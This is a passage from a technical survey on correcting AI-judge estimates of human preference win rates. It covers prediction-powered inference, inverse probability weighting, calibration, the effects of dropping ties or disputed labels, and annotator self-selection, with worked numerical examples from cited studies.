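*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assumes the most knowledge about labeling. The analyst must know each example's probability of being labeled by a human, which may vary with the recorded features and the machine predictions but must stay between fixed limits above 0 and below 1. The method runs the same analysis three times: with human labels on the gold subset, with machine labels on the gold subset, and with machine labels on everything else. All three use inverse probability weights. The method then adds the difference between the first two results to the third. To get an interval, it resamples the whole dataset many times and repeats the calculation, so the analyst doesn't need a new variance formula for each kind of analysis.

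In one illustration, Kluger and colleagues measured how housing prices vary with nighttime light. They drew 40,000 records, kept the true measurements for 1,500 of them, and repeated this 10,000 times. Treating satellite-based predictions as true measurements consistently overstated the relationship. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than those from the 1,500 complete records alone. But the researchers chose the 1,500 records uniformly at random, so the illustration doesn't test the correction when some records are more likely to be labeled than others.

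Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, present MAR-S ("missing at random structured data"), a general framework for deriving doubly robust estimators of averages, regression coefficients and other quantities from AI predictions. Sources differ on whether it assumes known labeling probabilities. According to Song and colleagues, it does, and Carlson and Dell argue for an extension to estimated probabilities but don't prove it. Carlson and Dell's own comparison of methods lists MAR-S as allowing unknown probabilities. Dell and Rambachan's presentation partly reconciles these accounts because it starts with known probabilities and then relaxes that assumption, with the loss of robustness described above.

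A correction method can allow unknown selection probabilities and still not work with every convenience sample. Carlson and Dell recommend collecting a validation sample that is random given recorded features. They write that if the available sample is not, the analyst needs further assumptions about how the AI model errs.

Datta and Polson (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, keep the PPI formula but replace the plain average of judge error with one weighted using estimated labeling probabilities. The Horvitz–Thompson version divides the weighted sum of errors by N. The Hájek version divides it by the sum of the weights, which introduces a slight bias in small samples but often reduces the variance. They credit the original PPI paper with the correction for known probabilities.

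Their basic intervals ignore the uncertainty in the estimated probabilities. For a more cautious interval, they suggest re-estimating the probabilities in each of many resamples. Their outline draws these resamples only from labeled cases. This can't work as written, because a classifier that predicts which cases get labeled also needs unlabeled cases. Resampling the full dataset, as Kluger and colleagues do, and refitting the classifier each time would avoid this.

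Standard theory assumes that every labeling probability stays above some fixed minimum, which fails when the pool keeps growing faster than the number of labels. If a team has 1,000 labels and its pool grows from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million, the labeled share falls from 1% to 0.01%. Testa and colleagues therefore let the probabilities shrink as the pool grows. Their estimator has the doubly robust form given above, with either known or estimated probabilities. Its precision depends on an effective sample size, the number of comparisons divided by the average of 1/π, which has to keep growing for the estimate to converge. In the running example, the average of 1/π is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 25 = 325, so the effective sample size is 100,000/325, or about 308.

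All these methods need the features that explain which examples were labeled, and old datasets often lack some of them, such as the language of a prompt or the model that wrote a response. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) handles these gaps by grouping records by which fields are missing and filling in those fields with a prediction model. For each group, the method also hides the same fields in the complete records, fills them in with the same model, and measures the resulting error. It needs complete records and a positive probability of each pattern of gaps, so it can't recover a feature that the old dataset never recorded.

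### How well estimated probabilities work

Datta and Polson tested their method on a simulated population of 10,000 with a true average of 0.498. Labeling depended on a recorded feature. The table shows the average error and the coverage of 95% intervals over 200 repetitions.

| Estimate | Error, 1% labeled | Coverage | Error, 5% labeled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled cases, unweighted | 0.104 | 41% | 0.097 | 0.5% |
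| Labeled cases, Horvitz–Thompson weights | 0.003 | 97.5% | 0.001 | 95% |
| PPI, unweighted | 0.008 | 96.5% | 0.005 | 94.5% |
| PPI, Hájek weights | 0.003 | 93% | 0.001 | 95% |

Weighting worked well, but unweighted PPI removed over 90% of the error on its own. The bias formula implies that the prediction errors had little to do with which examples were labeled, so there was little left for weighting to correct. Unweighted PPI also had slightly narrower intervals (0.178 wide, compared with 0.201 for weighted PPI, when 1% of examples were labeled). A judge that does badly on the comparisons most likely to be labeled, as in the running example, would be a harder test.

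Datta and Polson also used a US health survey, treating its participants as the whole population and estimating their mean body mass index. The probability of a label fell with age, from 88% at age 20 to 27% at age 80. The labeled participants alone gave an estimate that was 0.63 too low. Unweighted PPI was 0.02 too low and weighted PPI 0.01 too high. The unweighted result illustrates double robustness, though the paper doesn't describe it that way. Datta and Polson fitted a linear regression to the labeled participants and measured its errors on the same people. With the usual intercept, those errors average zero, so the unweighted correction was zero. The estimate was still accurate because the regression included age and so predicted well for the underrepresented older people.

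Datta and Polson conclude that estimating the probabilities makes essentially no difference when the model for them is correct. Their experiments don't show what happens when that model is wrong, which is the main concern with a convenience sample.

Testa and colleagues ran a more demanding simulation, with 100 labeled cases, 1,000 unlabeled ones and ten features. In a typical run, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score that determined labeling multiplied the odds of being labeled by more than 20. The doubly robust intervals covered the true average about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the outcome predictions alone covered it slightly too rarely, those based on inverse probability weighting alone far too rarely, and those based on the labeled cases alone almost never. Both models again had the correct form.

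Testa and colleagues' breast cancer example shows how MAR can fail in real data. They estimated how 20 genetic markers relate to survival time, treating 611 patients who had died of breast cancer as labeled and 1,231 who were alive or had died of something else as unlabeled. The doubly robust analysis found five significant markers, compared with three from the labeled patients alone. But patients who survive longer are less likely to have died of breast cancer by the end of the study, so labeling depends on the outcome. The researchers acknowledged this and repeated the analysis, restricting the unlabeled group to patients who had died of other causes. The similar results are only partly reassuring, because patients who would have survived breast cancer for longer also had more time to die of something else.

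### Why text is harder

These tests used at most a few dozen features, but a language model represents a prompt as hundreds or thousands of numbers. With that many, a classifier can often tell an old dataset from new traffic almost perfectly. It may use the subject matter, the year, the formatting, or the style of the models that wrote the responses.

Small differences across many features can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the gold subset and the pool differ only in their means, by half a standard deviation on each feature. The density ratio then has a mean square of exp(k/4) within the gold subset, where k is the number of features, so the effective sample size is the number of labels times exp(−k/4).

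| Features | Chance that a classifier can tell a gold comparison from one in the pool | Effective sample size of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 779 |
| 10 | 87% | 82 |
| 30 | 97% | Less than 1 |

The middle column is the chance that the classifier gives a gold comparison a higher score than one from new traffic. With 30 features, about half of the expected total weight falls on roughly 3 of the 1,000 gold comparisons, those that look most like new traffic. The density ratio in DB-DPO has the same problem.

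An analyst can restore overlap by dropping features, which is safe if a dropped feature predicts labeling but is unrelated to judge error given the other features. For example, if every old prompt ends with a line break and no new one does, the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, but dropping the line break feature does no harm. The identity of the model that wrote the responses may separate the sets just as well, but the judge could easily make different errors on the new model's responses. Dropping that feature improves the overlap plot without making the old labels more informative. Adding features makes MAR more plausible but overlap less plausible, and the analyst can't determine which features to keep from the labeled data alone.

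The judge's verdict or score is a good candidate feature for both models because it summarizes the text in a way related to the human label. Testa and colleagues show that adding a fixed function of the existing features does not improve precision in theory, but they note it can make the models much easier to specify in practice.

### What clipping does

Analysts commonly clip extreme weights at a cap, which reduces the variance but brings back some bias, as in DB-DPO. The direction of the bias depends on whether the analyst divides by N or by the sum of the weights.

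In the running example, the weights are 25 for hard comparisons and 400 for easy ones. The table shows the expected corrected win rate and its standard error in points, with the numbers of easy and hard labels held fixed.

| Cap | Divide by N | Divide by the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% (1.5) | 54% (1.5) |
| 200 | 54.8% (0.8) | 51.3% (1.4) |
| 100 | 55.2% (0.6) | 48% (1.4) |
| 25 | 55.5% (0.5) | 42% (1.8) |

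If the analyst divides by N, clipping leaves part of the judge's error on easy comparisons uncorrected, so the estimate moves toward the raw judge average. The judge errs by only two points on those comparisons, so a cap of 100 still lowers the typical total error from about 1.5 points to 1.3. If the analyst divides by the sum of the weights, clipping moves the estimate toward plain PPI. A cap of 100 then creates a six-point bias and barely reduces the standard error.

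If the pool and the gold subset both grew tenfold, the labeling probabilities and the weights would stay the same. The standard errors would fall by a factor of about three, but a fixed cap would leave the biases unchanged, so the cap has to rise as the data grow. The analyst can't determine the size of the bias from the data, because it depends on the judge's error where labels are scarcest.

Trimming is a more transparent alternative. The analyst drops the comparisons in the pool that resemble few or no labeled ones and reports a win rate for the rest. This avoids extreme weights, but the win rate then applies to a smaller target population, which may leave out the new traffic the team cared about.

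### Checks and what they miss

An overlap plot shows the estimated labeling probabilities for labeled and unlabeled comparisons side by side. If many unlabeled comparisons have estimates close to zero and few labeled ones do, the gold subset provides little information about them. But the plot reflects only the features the classifier uses, so a classifier that ignores all features gives every comparison the same probability and shows perfect overlap.

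The plot also can't establish MAR. Testa and colleagues estimated the average position of a phone in a library from Bluetooth signals, with 1,420 known positions and 5,191 unknown ones. The estimated labeling probabilities varied widely, and they interpreted this as a possible sign of MAR. The variation is evidence against MCAR, but the same plot could arise if labeling also depended on the position itself.

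The analyst can estimate the effective sample size from the gold subset's weights as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the running example, the effective sample size is 100,000² / (800 × 25² + 200 × 400²), or about 308, the same as Testa and colleagues' formula gives. A low value means that a few comparisons dominate the estimate. The calculation does not account for the judge's accuracy, though. The judge errs less on the easy comparisons, which carry the large weights, so these 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 610 random ones. Overstating the effective sample size is more dangerous than understating it. If a kind of comparison is absent from the gold subset, its large weights are absent from the formula, and the result is misleadingly high. With the 30 features above, the value calculated from an actual sample would always be at least 1, and usually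 well above the theoretical value.

Balance checks compare the features of the weighted gold subset with those of the pool. The judge's verdict is the most useful feature to check. In the running example, the judge prefers A on 72% of the gold subset before weighting and on 60% of the pool. The right weights bring the 72% down to 60%. The analyst should compare whole distributions as well as averages, and do so within topics. Song and colleagues suggest standardized differences in means and several tests for comparing distributions.

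A sample that is balanced on the judge's verdicts may not be balanced on the judge's errors. Suppose the judge is right on average on half of the hard comparisons and overstates A's win rate by 44 points on the other half, with similar verdicts on both. If staff collected hard examples only from the half where they had noticed mistakes, the weighted correction would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 44 = 10.4 points instead of 6. The sample would pass every balance check, but the estimate of A's win rate would be 49.6%.

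An analyst can test the whole procedure with a second AI judge. The analyst treats the second judge's verdicts as the human labels, hides them outside the gold subset, and estimates the win rate under that judge with the same features and weighting method. Because the second judge's verdicts are available for the whole pool, the analyst can compare the estimate with the win rate computed from all of them. If the estimate is clearly wrong, the weights are inadequate. An accurate estimate is weaker evidence that the weights are adequate, because both judges may make the same mistakes and the test would not detect selection on those. Carlson and Dell report that the errors of commercial frontier models are strongly correlated in their own applications.

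Fresh human labels on a random sample are a more direct test. In the running example, 200 such labels would estimate the judge's average error with a standard error of about 2.6 points. That is precise enough to detect the 12-point error of plain PPI, but not to reliably detect the 4.4-point error from the staff's collection of mistakes.

### Matching known totals

Survey statisticians often skip the labeling model and calibrate the sample directly. Calibration starts with any set of weights, such as equal ones, and changes them only as much as needed to make the weighted sample match known population totals. If a team knows that its pool has 20,000 hard comparisons and 80,000 easy ones, calibration gives each of the 800 hard labels a weight of 25 and each of the 200 easy labels a weight of 400. A labeling model based on difficulty gives the same weights.

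The analyst needs only totals for the pool, not a record of every comparison in it. This helps when privacy rules prevent a product team from sharing its prompts, because the team might still share the number of prompts by language, topic and month.

The judge's average verdict can be one of the totals, and calibration then includes the PPI correction. The weighted PPI estimate, with weights scaled to average 1 over the gold subset, is

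(average of j over all N comparisons) + (weighted average of h) − (weighted average of j).

If the weights make the last term equal the first, those two terms cancel and leave the weighted average of the human labels. The generalized regression estimator gives a similar result by adjusting the estimate instead of the weights. PPI++ is the version of this estimator that uses only the judge's verdict, and Datta and Polson give the general formula for any set of features with known totals.

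Calibration also has a form of double robustness. In its simplest version, each weight is a linear function of the calibrated features. Under MAR, the estimate is consistent if the average human label is linear in those features, because weights that match the feature totals also match the total of the average label. It is also consistent if the inverse labeling probability is linear in the features, because the calibrated weights then approach the correct ones.

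A gold subset can match the pool on each feature separately and still miss some combinations of features. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of English coding, Spanish coding, English chat and Spanish chat prompts. A gold subset split equally between English coding and Spanish chat prompts matches the pool's proportions for both task and language, so calibrating to those proportions leaves the weights equal. But the subset has no Spanish coding or English chat prompts, which make up half of the pool. A table of label counts for each combination would reveal the gap, but only new human labels or an assumption about the judge's error on those prompts could fill it.

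## What happens when hard, tied or disputed comparisons are filtered out?

A team can also deliberately discard comparisons that look too difficult, close or noisy. The effect on the correction depends on what the filter uses and where the team applies it. Filtering the whole pool on recorded features, before drawing the gold subset, narrows the target population but adds no bias. Filtering only the gold subset on recorded features leaves the labels missing at random (MAR), so weighting can correct the estimate if some comparisons of every kind remain. Filtering on the human answers, for example by dropping ties, makes the labels missing not at random (MNAR), and weights based on recorded features generally can't remove the resulting bias.

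### Filtering the pool or only the gold subset

In the running example, the judge puts A's win rate at 60%, but the true rate is 54%. The judge overstates the rate by 22 points on the hard fifth of the pool and by 2 points on the rest.

Suppose the team removes the hard comparisons from the pool, then draws 1,000 of the remaining ones at random for people to label. The judge prefers A in 56% of the remaining pool and overstates A's win rate by 2 points on average, so the corrected win rate is 54%. This estimate is unbiased for the easy comparisons. It also matches the full pool's win rate, but only because people prefer A equally often in easy and hard comparisons. If A won 40% of the hard comparisons, the full pool's win rate would be 51.2%, but the filtered estimate would still be 54%.

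If the team instead deletes the hard comparisons from only the gold subset, the estimate is 58%, as with the all-easy gold subset earlier. This estimate is wrong for both the full pool and the easy comparisons.

If a team discards only some of the hard labels, it can correct the estimate by giving the remaining ones more weight. Suppose a random draw yields 200 hard and 800 easy labels, and the team keeps only a random quarter of the hard ones. The average judge error across the remaining labels falls to 3.2 points, and the corrected win rate is 56.8%. Counting each remaining hard label four times brings the win rate back to 54%, but the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 if the team had kept all the labels.

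### DeDPO's filtered pool

Pham and colleagues drew their human-labeled quarter at random from the 5,000 pairs that PickScore had ranked highest. Their correction is therefore unbiased for those pairs, but not for the ambiguous or low-quality pairs that the ranking removed. They filtered the pairs because they had few human labels and wanted a cleaner human-labeled subset.

Because PickScore was also an evaluation metric, they repeated the comparison on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs drawn at random without ranking. The ImageReward rows give the percentage of test prompts on which each method ranked first. PixArt-Σ is an image generator with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion.

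| Generator and metric | 1,250 human labels only | Naive mixing | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 21.67 | 21.69 | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | 19.11 | 23.13 | 28.65 | 29.11 |
| PixArt-Σ, PickScore | 22.34 | 22.57 | 22.58 | 22.67 |
| PixArt-Σ, ImageReward | 18.99 | 22.23 | 28.67 | 30.11 |

DeDPO still beats naive mixing without the filter, but its PickScore advantage is smaller than on the filtered pool. The advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.06 to 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. The ImageReward gains for Stable Diffusion are not comparable across the two experiments, because the main experiment ranked five methods and the unfiltered one ranked four.

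Pham and colleagues also argue that the filter can't by itself explain DeDPO's advantage, because every method trained on the same filtered pool. The comparison is therefore fair, but the filter can still change the size of the gain if the judge makes different errors on the removed pairs than on the pairs that were kept.

### Dropping disputed comparisons

Suppose three people label each of 1,000 comparisons in a random gold subset, and the team uses the majority vote as the human label. The judge picks A in 60% of the comparisons in the whole pool.

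| Gold comparisons | Number | Judge agrees with majority | Judge wrongly picks A | Judge wrongly picks B | Average judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 600 | 95% | 21 | 9 | 2 points |
| Split two to one | 400 | 60% | 124 | 36 | 22 points |
| All | 1,000 | 81% | 145 | 45 | 10 points |

With all the labels, the corrected win rate is 50%. If the team keeps only the unanimous comparisons, the judge appears to agree with people 95% of the time instead of 81%. The correction falls from 10 points to 2, and the corrected win rate becomes 58%.

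The team can't fix this by applying the same filter to the pool, because nobody knows which unlabeled comparisons would divide people, so the judge's verdicts on those comparisons stay in its 60% average. Weighting helps only if recorded features account for the disputes. If people disagree equally often in every topic and language, weights based on topic and language are all equal, and the estimate stays at 58%.

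Dropping split comparisons doesn't always shrink the correction. If the judge's 160 mistakes on them had gone equally in both directions, its overall error would have been 1.2 points, and the unanimous comparisons alone would have given too large a correction.

Strict agreement rules can also discard most of the data. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied human ratings of software artifacts, including 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. All six raters gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases, and for how well it explained the reason for the change in 21%.

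### Dropping ties

An analyst can include a tie in the correction by setting the human label to 0.5. Suppose people prefer A on 40 of every 100 comparisons, prefer B on 35 and call 25 a tie. The judge always picks a winner. On the 75 comparisons where people have a preference, it picks A 43 times, three more than people do. On the 25 ties, it picks A 20 times, perhaps because A's answers are longer and little else separates them from B's.

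The judge's overall average is therefore 63%, and it overestimates the win rate by 4 points on decided comparisons and 30 points on ties. If the team drops the ties from the gold subset, it subtracts only 4 points and reports 59%. The true win rate is 52.5% if a tie counts as half a win, or 53.3% if ties are excluded, so 59% is too high under both definitions.

The win rate among decided comparisons is a reasonable target, but the analyst has to estimate it as a ratio:

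(corrected share of comparisons on which people prefer A) / (corrected share on which they prefer either response).

Both shares use the whole gold subset, including the ties. In the example, the ratio is 40/75, or 53.3%.

Real judges can behave much like the one in this example. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons as ties and was poor at identifying those that people had labeled as ties.

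Researchers sometimes have a good reason to drop ties. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) asked how many judgments it takes to detect which of two models people prefer, and discarded ties because they don't favor either model. Lee calls this a best-case analysis. Ties were concentrated where the preference between two models was weak, and including them reduced the estimated margins.

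Other researchers keep ties as a third answer. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, so indifference was itself informative. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Davidson (1970). Leaving out their term for presentation order, and writing v for exp(r), the probability of a tie is

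ν√(v₁v₂) / (v₁ + v₂ + ν√(v₁v₂)),

where ν controls how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, the probability is 33% when the scores are equal and 24% when one response leads by two points. A tie is therefore evidence that the two scores are close, and dropping it loses that evidence.

The simplest way to train on a tie is to label it 0.5. *RENEW* (2026) compared this with excluding ties when training models to predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. The differences were small and inconsistent. But the labels came from exact measurements of prediction error, so the experiment had no biased judge whose errors could be concentrated on ties.

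### How exclusions change reported agreement

In an early study of AI judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons when ties were left out, while people agreed with each other on 81%. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, so leaving out ties also left out the cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself. These cases may not be rare when responses are close, since GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time in a separate test on pairs of similar answers.

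*VideoScore2* (2025) reports how often several automatic scorers agree with human preferences about videos, with and without ties. Excluding ties raised ImageReward's overall accuracy from 47.1% to 58.6%, and that of DeQA-Score, another image scorer, from 53.9% to 67.9%. A scorer that always picks a winner gets every tie wrong, which may explain much of the difference.

Dropping ties can also make a judge look worse. *R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on four aspects of image editing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy was 37.8% with ties and 17.8% without. The model probably gave many pairs equal scores, since guessing a winner would be right half the time on pairs without ties. Equal scores are correct when people also judged the pair a tie, but wrong when they had a preference.

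Researchers may also exclude the comparisons that the AI judge itself rates as ties. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, VisionReward rated 21% of pairs as ties. It ranked second among nine models when the researchers dropped each model's own ties, and seventh when they counted them as wrong. An analyst can apply this filter to a whole pool, because the judge's verdict is known for every pair, but the filter favors judges that abstain on difficult pairs.

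The effect of such a filter depends on how many comparisons it removes. *SESSE* (2026) used a second AI method that splits each evaluation into separate votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, was right on 94.5% of the pairs where this method picked a winner and 69.5% of the pairs it scored as tied. Only 3.5% of pairs were tied, so removing them would raise Gemini's overall accuracy only from 93.6% to 94.5%.

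Selecting only disputed items creates a different distortion, because human raters agree poorly on those items by construction, while the AI judge's ratings weren't used to choose them. On disputed code summaries, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform a human rater at judging whether a summary covered the right content. A held-out human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

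Clinical simulations show the effect of difficulty more cleanly, because the true answers are known. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a model whose predicted probabilities were exactly right. They varied which cases had labels:

| Cases more likely to have labels | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
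| None (the full population) | 75% | 0.84 |
| Hard | 63% | 0.68 |
| Easy | 85% | 0.91 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Weighting by the known labeling probabilities recovered the true values in both selected samples.

Corbin and colleagues also tested labeling positive cases at twice the rate of negative ones, and the reverse. Accuracy and AUROC didn't change, but the model falsely appeared to underestimate risk in the first test and overestimate it in the second. Accuracy was stable only because the model was equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Similarly, an AI judge's measured agreement with people can be right while the estimate of its average error, which the correction uses, is wrong. Weighting worked here too, but it relied on labeling rates that the researchers had set and a real team wouldn't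 know.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some teams filter out annotators instead of comparisons. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistently 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

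Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, so filtering for consistency also selects stricter people. If an AI judge's average rating were 10 points above the average for all annotators, it would be only about 3 points above the average for the more consistent half. Using only that half would therefore shrink the correction from 10 points to about 3.

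Ghafouri and colleagues treat the link as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward permissive ratings. The rating scale may explain part of the link, because they count ratings of similar prompts as inconsistent when they differ by at least 15 points. A person who rates almost everything near 100 will rarely produce such a difference, even if they answer carelessly.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so weighting the remaining annotators by those traits would not correct for the filtering. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

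Even with reliable ratings, the team still has to decide whose preferences to measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so either panel would have passed a reliability check.

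### When filtering helps

Keeping every label can also cause bias, because some labels don't record a preference at all. If a fraction c of labels are random clicks, the expected human average is

(1 − c)θ + c/2.

If the true win rate is 70% and 20% of labels are random clicks, the human labels show a win rate of 66%, and the corrected estimate is also 4 points too low. Removing the random clicks fixes this if the team can identify them without using the preferences. For example, Ai and colleagues used an attention-check question with a verifiable answer. The annotators who fail must also resemble those who pass in their preferences and in the comparisons they judged. Otherwise, the filter changes the target population.

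The case for removing difficult examples is strongest in training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty in three steps:

1. They split the training comparisons in half and trained a reference model on each half with DPO.
2. They used each model to calculate the loss on the half it had not seen, and repeated the process with three different splits.
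3. They ranked comparisons by average loss and trained the final model on those with the lowest loss.

For Llama-3-8B, training on the easiest half raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 15.5% to 25.3%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that most of those labels were not simply wrong. The best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the discarded examples were too difficult for the smaller models. They tested only DPO, and their method tends to favor longer responses.

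Other results conflict on which pairs to remove. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), a Llama model trained on pairs with a small gap in reward scores had a length-controlled win rate of 34.63%, compared with 48.18% for a large gap. Choosing the most extreme pairs available was about 3 points worse than the best choice. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that they are the most informative.

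Huang and colleagues warn that unreliable AI labels often fall on borderline cases that are particularly important for training a reward model. They therefore have the AI rescore the riskiest 5%, with similar human-scored examples in the prompt, and discard only those that remain unreliable.

These results can justify filtering training data, but not filtering the gold subset used to measure judge error. Gao and colleagues' difficulty score is a loss that depends on the preference label, and it is high when the reference model favors the response the label rejects. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the model and the label agree. If a team used the same model as its judge and kept only gold comparisons below that threshold, the measured judge error and the resulting correction would both be zero.

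A team can avoid the conflict by filtering its training data while keeping a separate, unfiltered random sample to evaluate the judge. If the gold labels also enter the training loss, as in DeDPO, the team can filter the pool on recorded features before drawing the gold subset.

### Recording what was excluded

The safest practice is to keep every comparison from the random draw, store each person's original answer, and record a reason for every exclusion. The team can then report the corrected win rate with and without the excluded comparisons, and the number excluded for each reason. In the example with three annotators, readers would see both win rates, 50% and 58%, and the 400 split votes that account for the difference. He and colleagues similarly recommend reporting judge performance separately for each level of human agreement, alongside a human's performance on the same items.

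Storing the original answers also lets the team decide later which preference to estimate. A two-to-one vote for A can count as 1 if the team wants the majority's preference, or as two thirds if it wants the average of individual preferences. Some excluded comparisons, such as those that failed to load, have no answers to restore, so the team can only put bounds on the effect of excluding them.

When excluded comparisons are expensive to review, the team can review a random sample of them. Corbin and colleagues used this idea for a hospital system that discourages doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. The system prevents the easiest cases from getting labels, so its measured AUROC fell by up to 20% in simulations. The researchers withheld a random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and gave those cases a weight of 20, which recovered the true performance.

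In the example with three annotators, suppose the team distrusts the 400 split votes but can get experts to review only 40. It can choose those at random and count each ten times. If the experts' answers show the same pattern of judge errors as the majority votes, the standard error is about 3.8 points, compared with 1.3 for reviewing all 400. The estimate is imprecise, but dropping all the split votes gave an error of 8 points.

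## What happens when annotators decide whether to answer?

A team can draw comparisons at random and still get a non-random gold subset, because people choose whether to answer. They decide whether to become annotators, which tasks to accept and which items to skip, and product users decide whether to click a thumbs-up. Weighting can correct for these choices if recorded facts about the person and the comparison explain them. Weighting fails when people don't answer because of what they would have said, which is common with volunteered feedback.

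### People as part of the target population

When people disagree, each human label belongs to a pair of one person and one comparison. The target population is then a set of such pairs, for example every customer of a product paired with every comparison from last month. The labeling probability is the chance that a given person labels a given comparison.

Suppose half of the customers are experts, who prefer A 40% of the time, and half are novices, who prefer A 70% of the time. A's true win rate is 55%, and the judge's estimate is 60%. The team draws comparisons at random and sends them to equal numbers of experts and novices. The experts label every comparison they receive, but the novices label only half of theirs. Novices therefore supply a third of the labels, the human average is 50%, and the judge's error looks like 10 points instead of 5. The corrected win rate is 50%, even though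 the comparisons were drawn at random. If the team recorded who was a novice, it can count each novice's label twice and get 55%.

### Four points of self-selection

Demographic records can make selection into the annotator pool missing at random (MAR) if people who join judge like non-joiners of the same age, education and so on. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study that recruited 23,404 paid participants in 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Such quotas correct the mix of groups, but everyone in the study had still signed up to a paid research platform. Public voting sites usually have no demographic records.

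**Accepting a task.** Annotators on an open marketplace see a task's title, topic and rate of pay before they decide whether to accept it. A platform can record who saw the listing, so the team can model acceptance using those annotators' past work and stated expertise. The missing-at-random (MAR) assumption fails if, for example, annotators accept a task about political answers because they hold strong views on politics.

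When an annotator skips or abandons an item, the team has the most information to work with because it knows both the annotator and the comparison. Skipping because a response is long, technical or in a second language can be missing at random (MAR). Skipping because the two responses seem equally good is missing not at random (MNAR), since the reason for skipping is the very judgment the label would have recorded.

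In the running example, the judge overstates A's win rate by 22 points on the hard fifth of the pool and by 2 points on the rest. If annotators skip 60% of the hard comparisons and 10% of the easy ones, a random draw of 1,000 yields only 80 hard and 720 easy labels. The measured error falls from 6 points to 4, and the corrected win rate is 56% instead of 54%. Weighting by difficulty fixes this only if the annotators who skipped hard comparisons would have answered them the same way as those who did answer.

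Whether users volunteer a reaction or a vote depends directly on their judgment of the answer. A user who clicks thumbs-down, for example, usually does so because the answer was bad. Conditioning on topic and length therefore rarely makes the labels missing at random (MAR).

### Weighting for who rates and what they finish

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the first three kinds of selection together. It uses ratings of single responses, but the method applies equally to comparisons. Each assignment of an item to a rater has a completion indicator C, which is 1 if the rater provides a rating and 0 otherwise. Someone who quits halfway and someone the team removes for failing an attention check both count as 0.

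The method uses two quantities for each kind of assignment, meaning a rater with certain traits and an item with certain content:

- ω is how common that kind is in the target population, divided by how common it is among the assignments the team made. A value other than 1 indicates covariate shift, a difference between the two mixes.
- π is the probability that the rater completes the assignment.

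A completed rating gets a weight of ω/π. Suppose people over 45 make up 40% of a product's users but only 20% of its annotators, and they complete half of their assignments. Their ω is 40/20, or 2, and their π is 0.5, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 4. Younger people make up 60% of users and 80% of annotators, and they complete 90% of their assignments. Their ω is 60/80, or 0.75, and their π is 0.9, so each of their ratings gets a weight of about 0.83.

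With m again the predicted human rating, the estimate is

(average of m over the target population) + (average of C × (ω/π) × (h − m) over all assignments).

This is the doubly robust estimator from the section on convenience samples, with ω/π as a combined weight.

The usual approach fits one model for ω and another for π and divides the results, so a small error in a small π becomes a large error in the weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead train one network to output the whole ratio, β, by minimizing

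(average of C × β² over the assignments) − 2 × (average of β over the target population).

To see why this works, suppose one kind of assignment makes up a share s of the assignments and a share t of the target population. Its contribution is sπβ² − 2tβ, which is lowest at β = t/(sπ) = ω/π.

### What persona ratings add

Guerdan and colleagues predict m from the rater's traits, the content and a persona rating, which they get by telling a language model to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age and education. The persona rating is one more input to a model that learns from real ratings, not a substitute for the human rating, so a persona that is consistently two points too generous does no harm.

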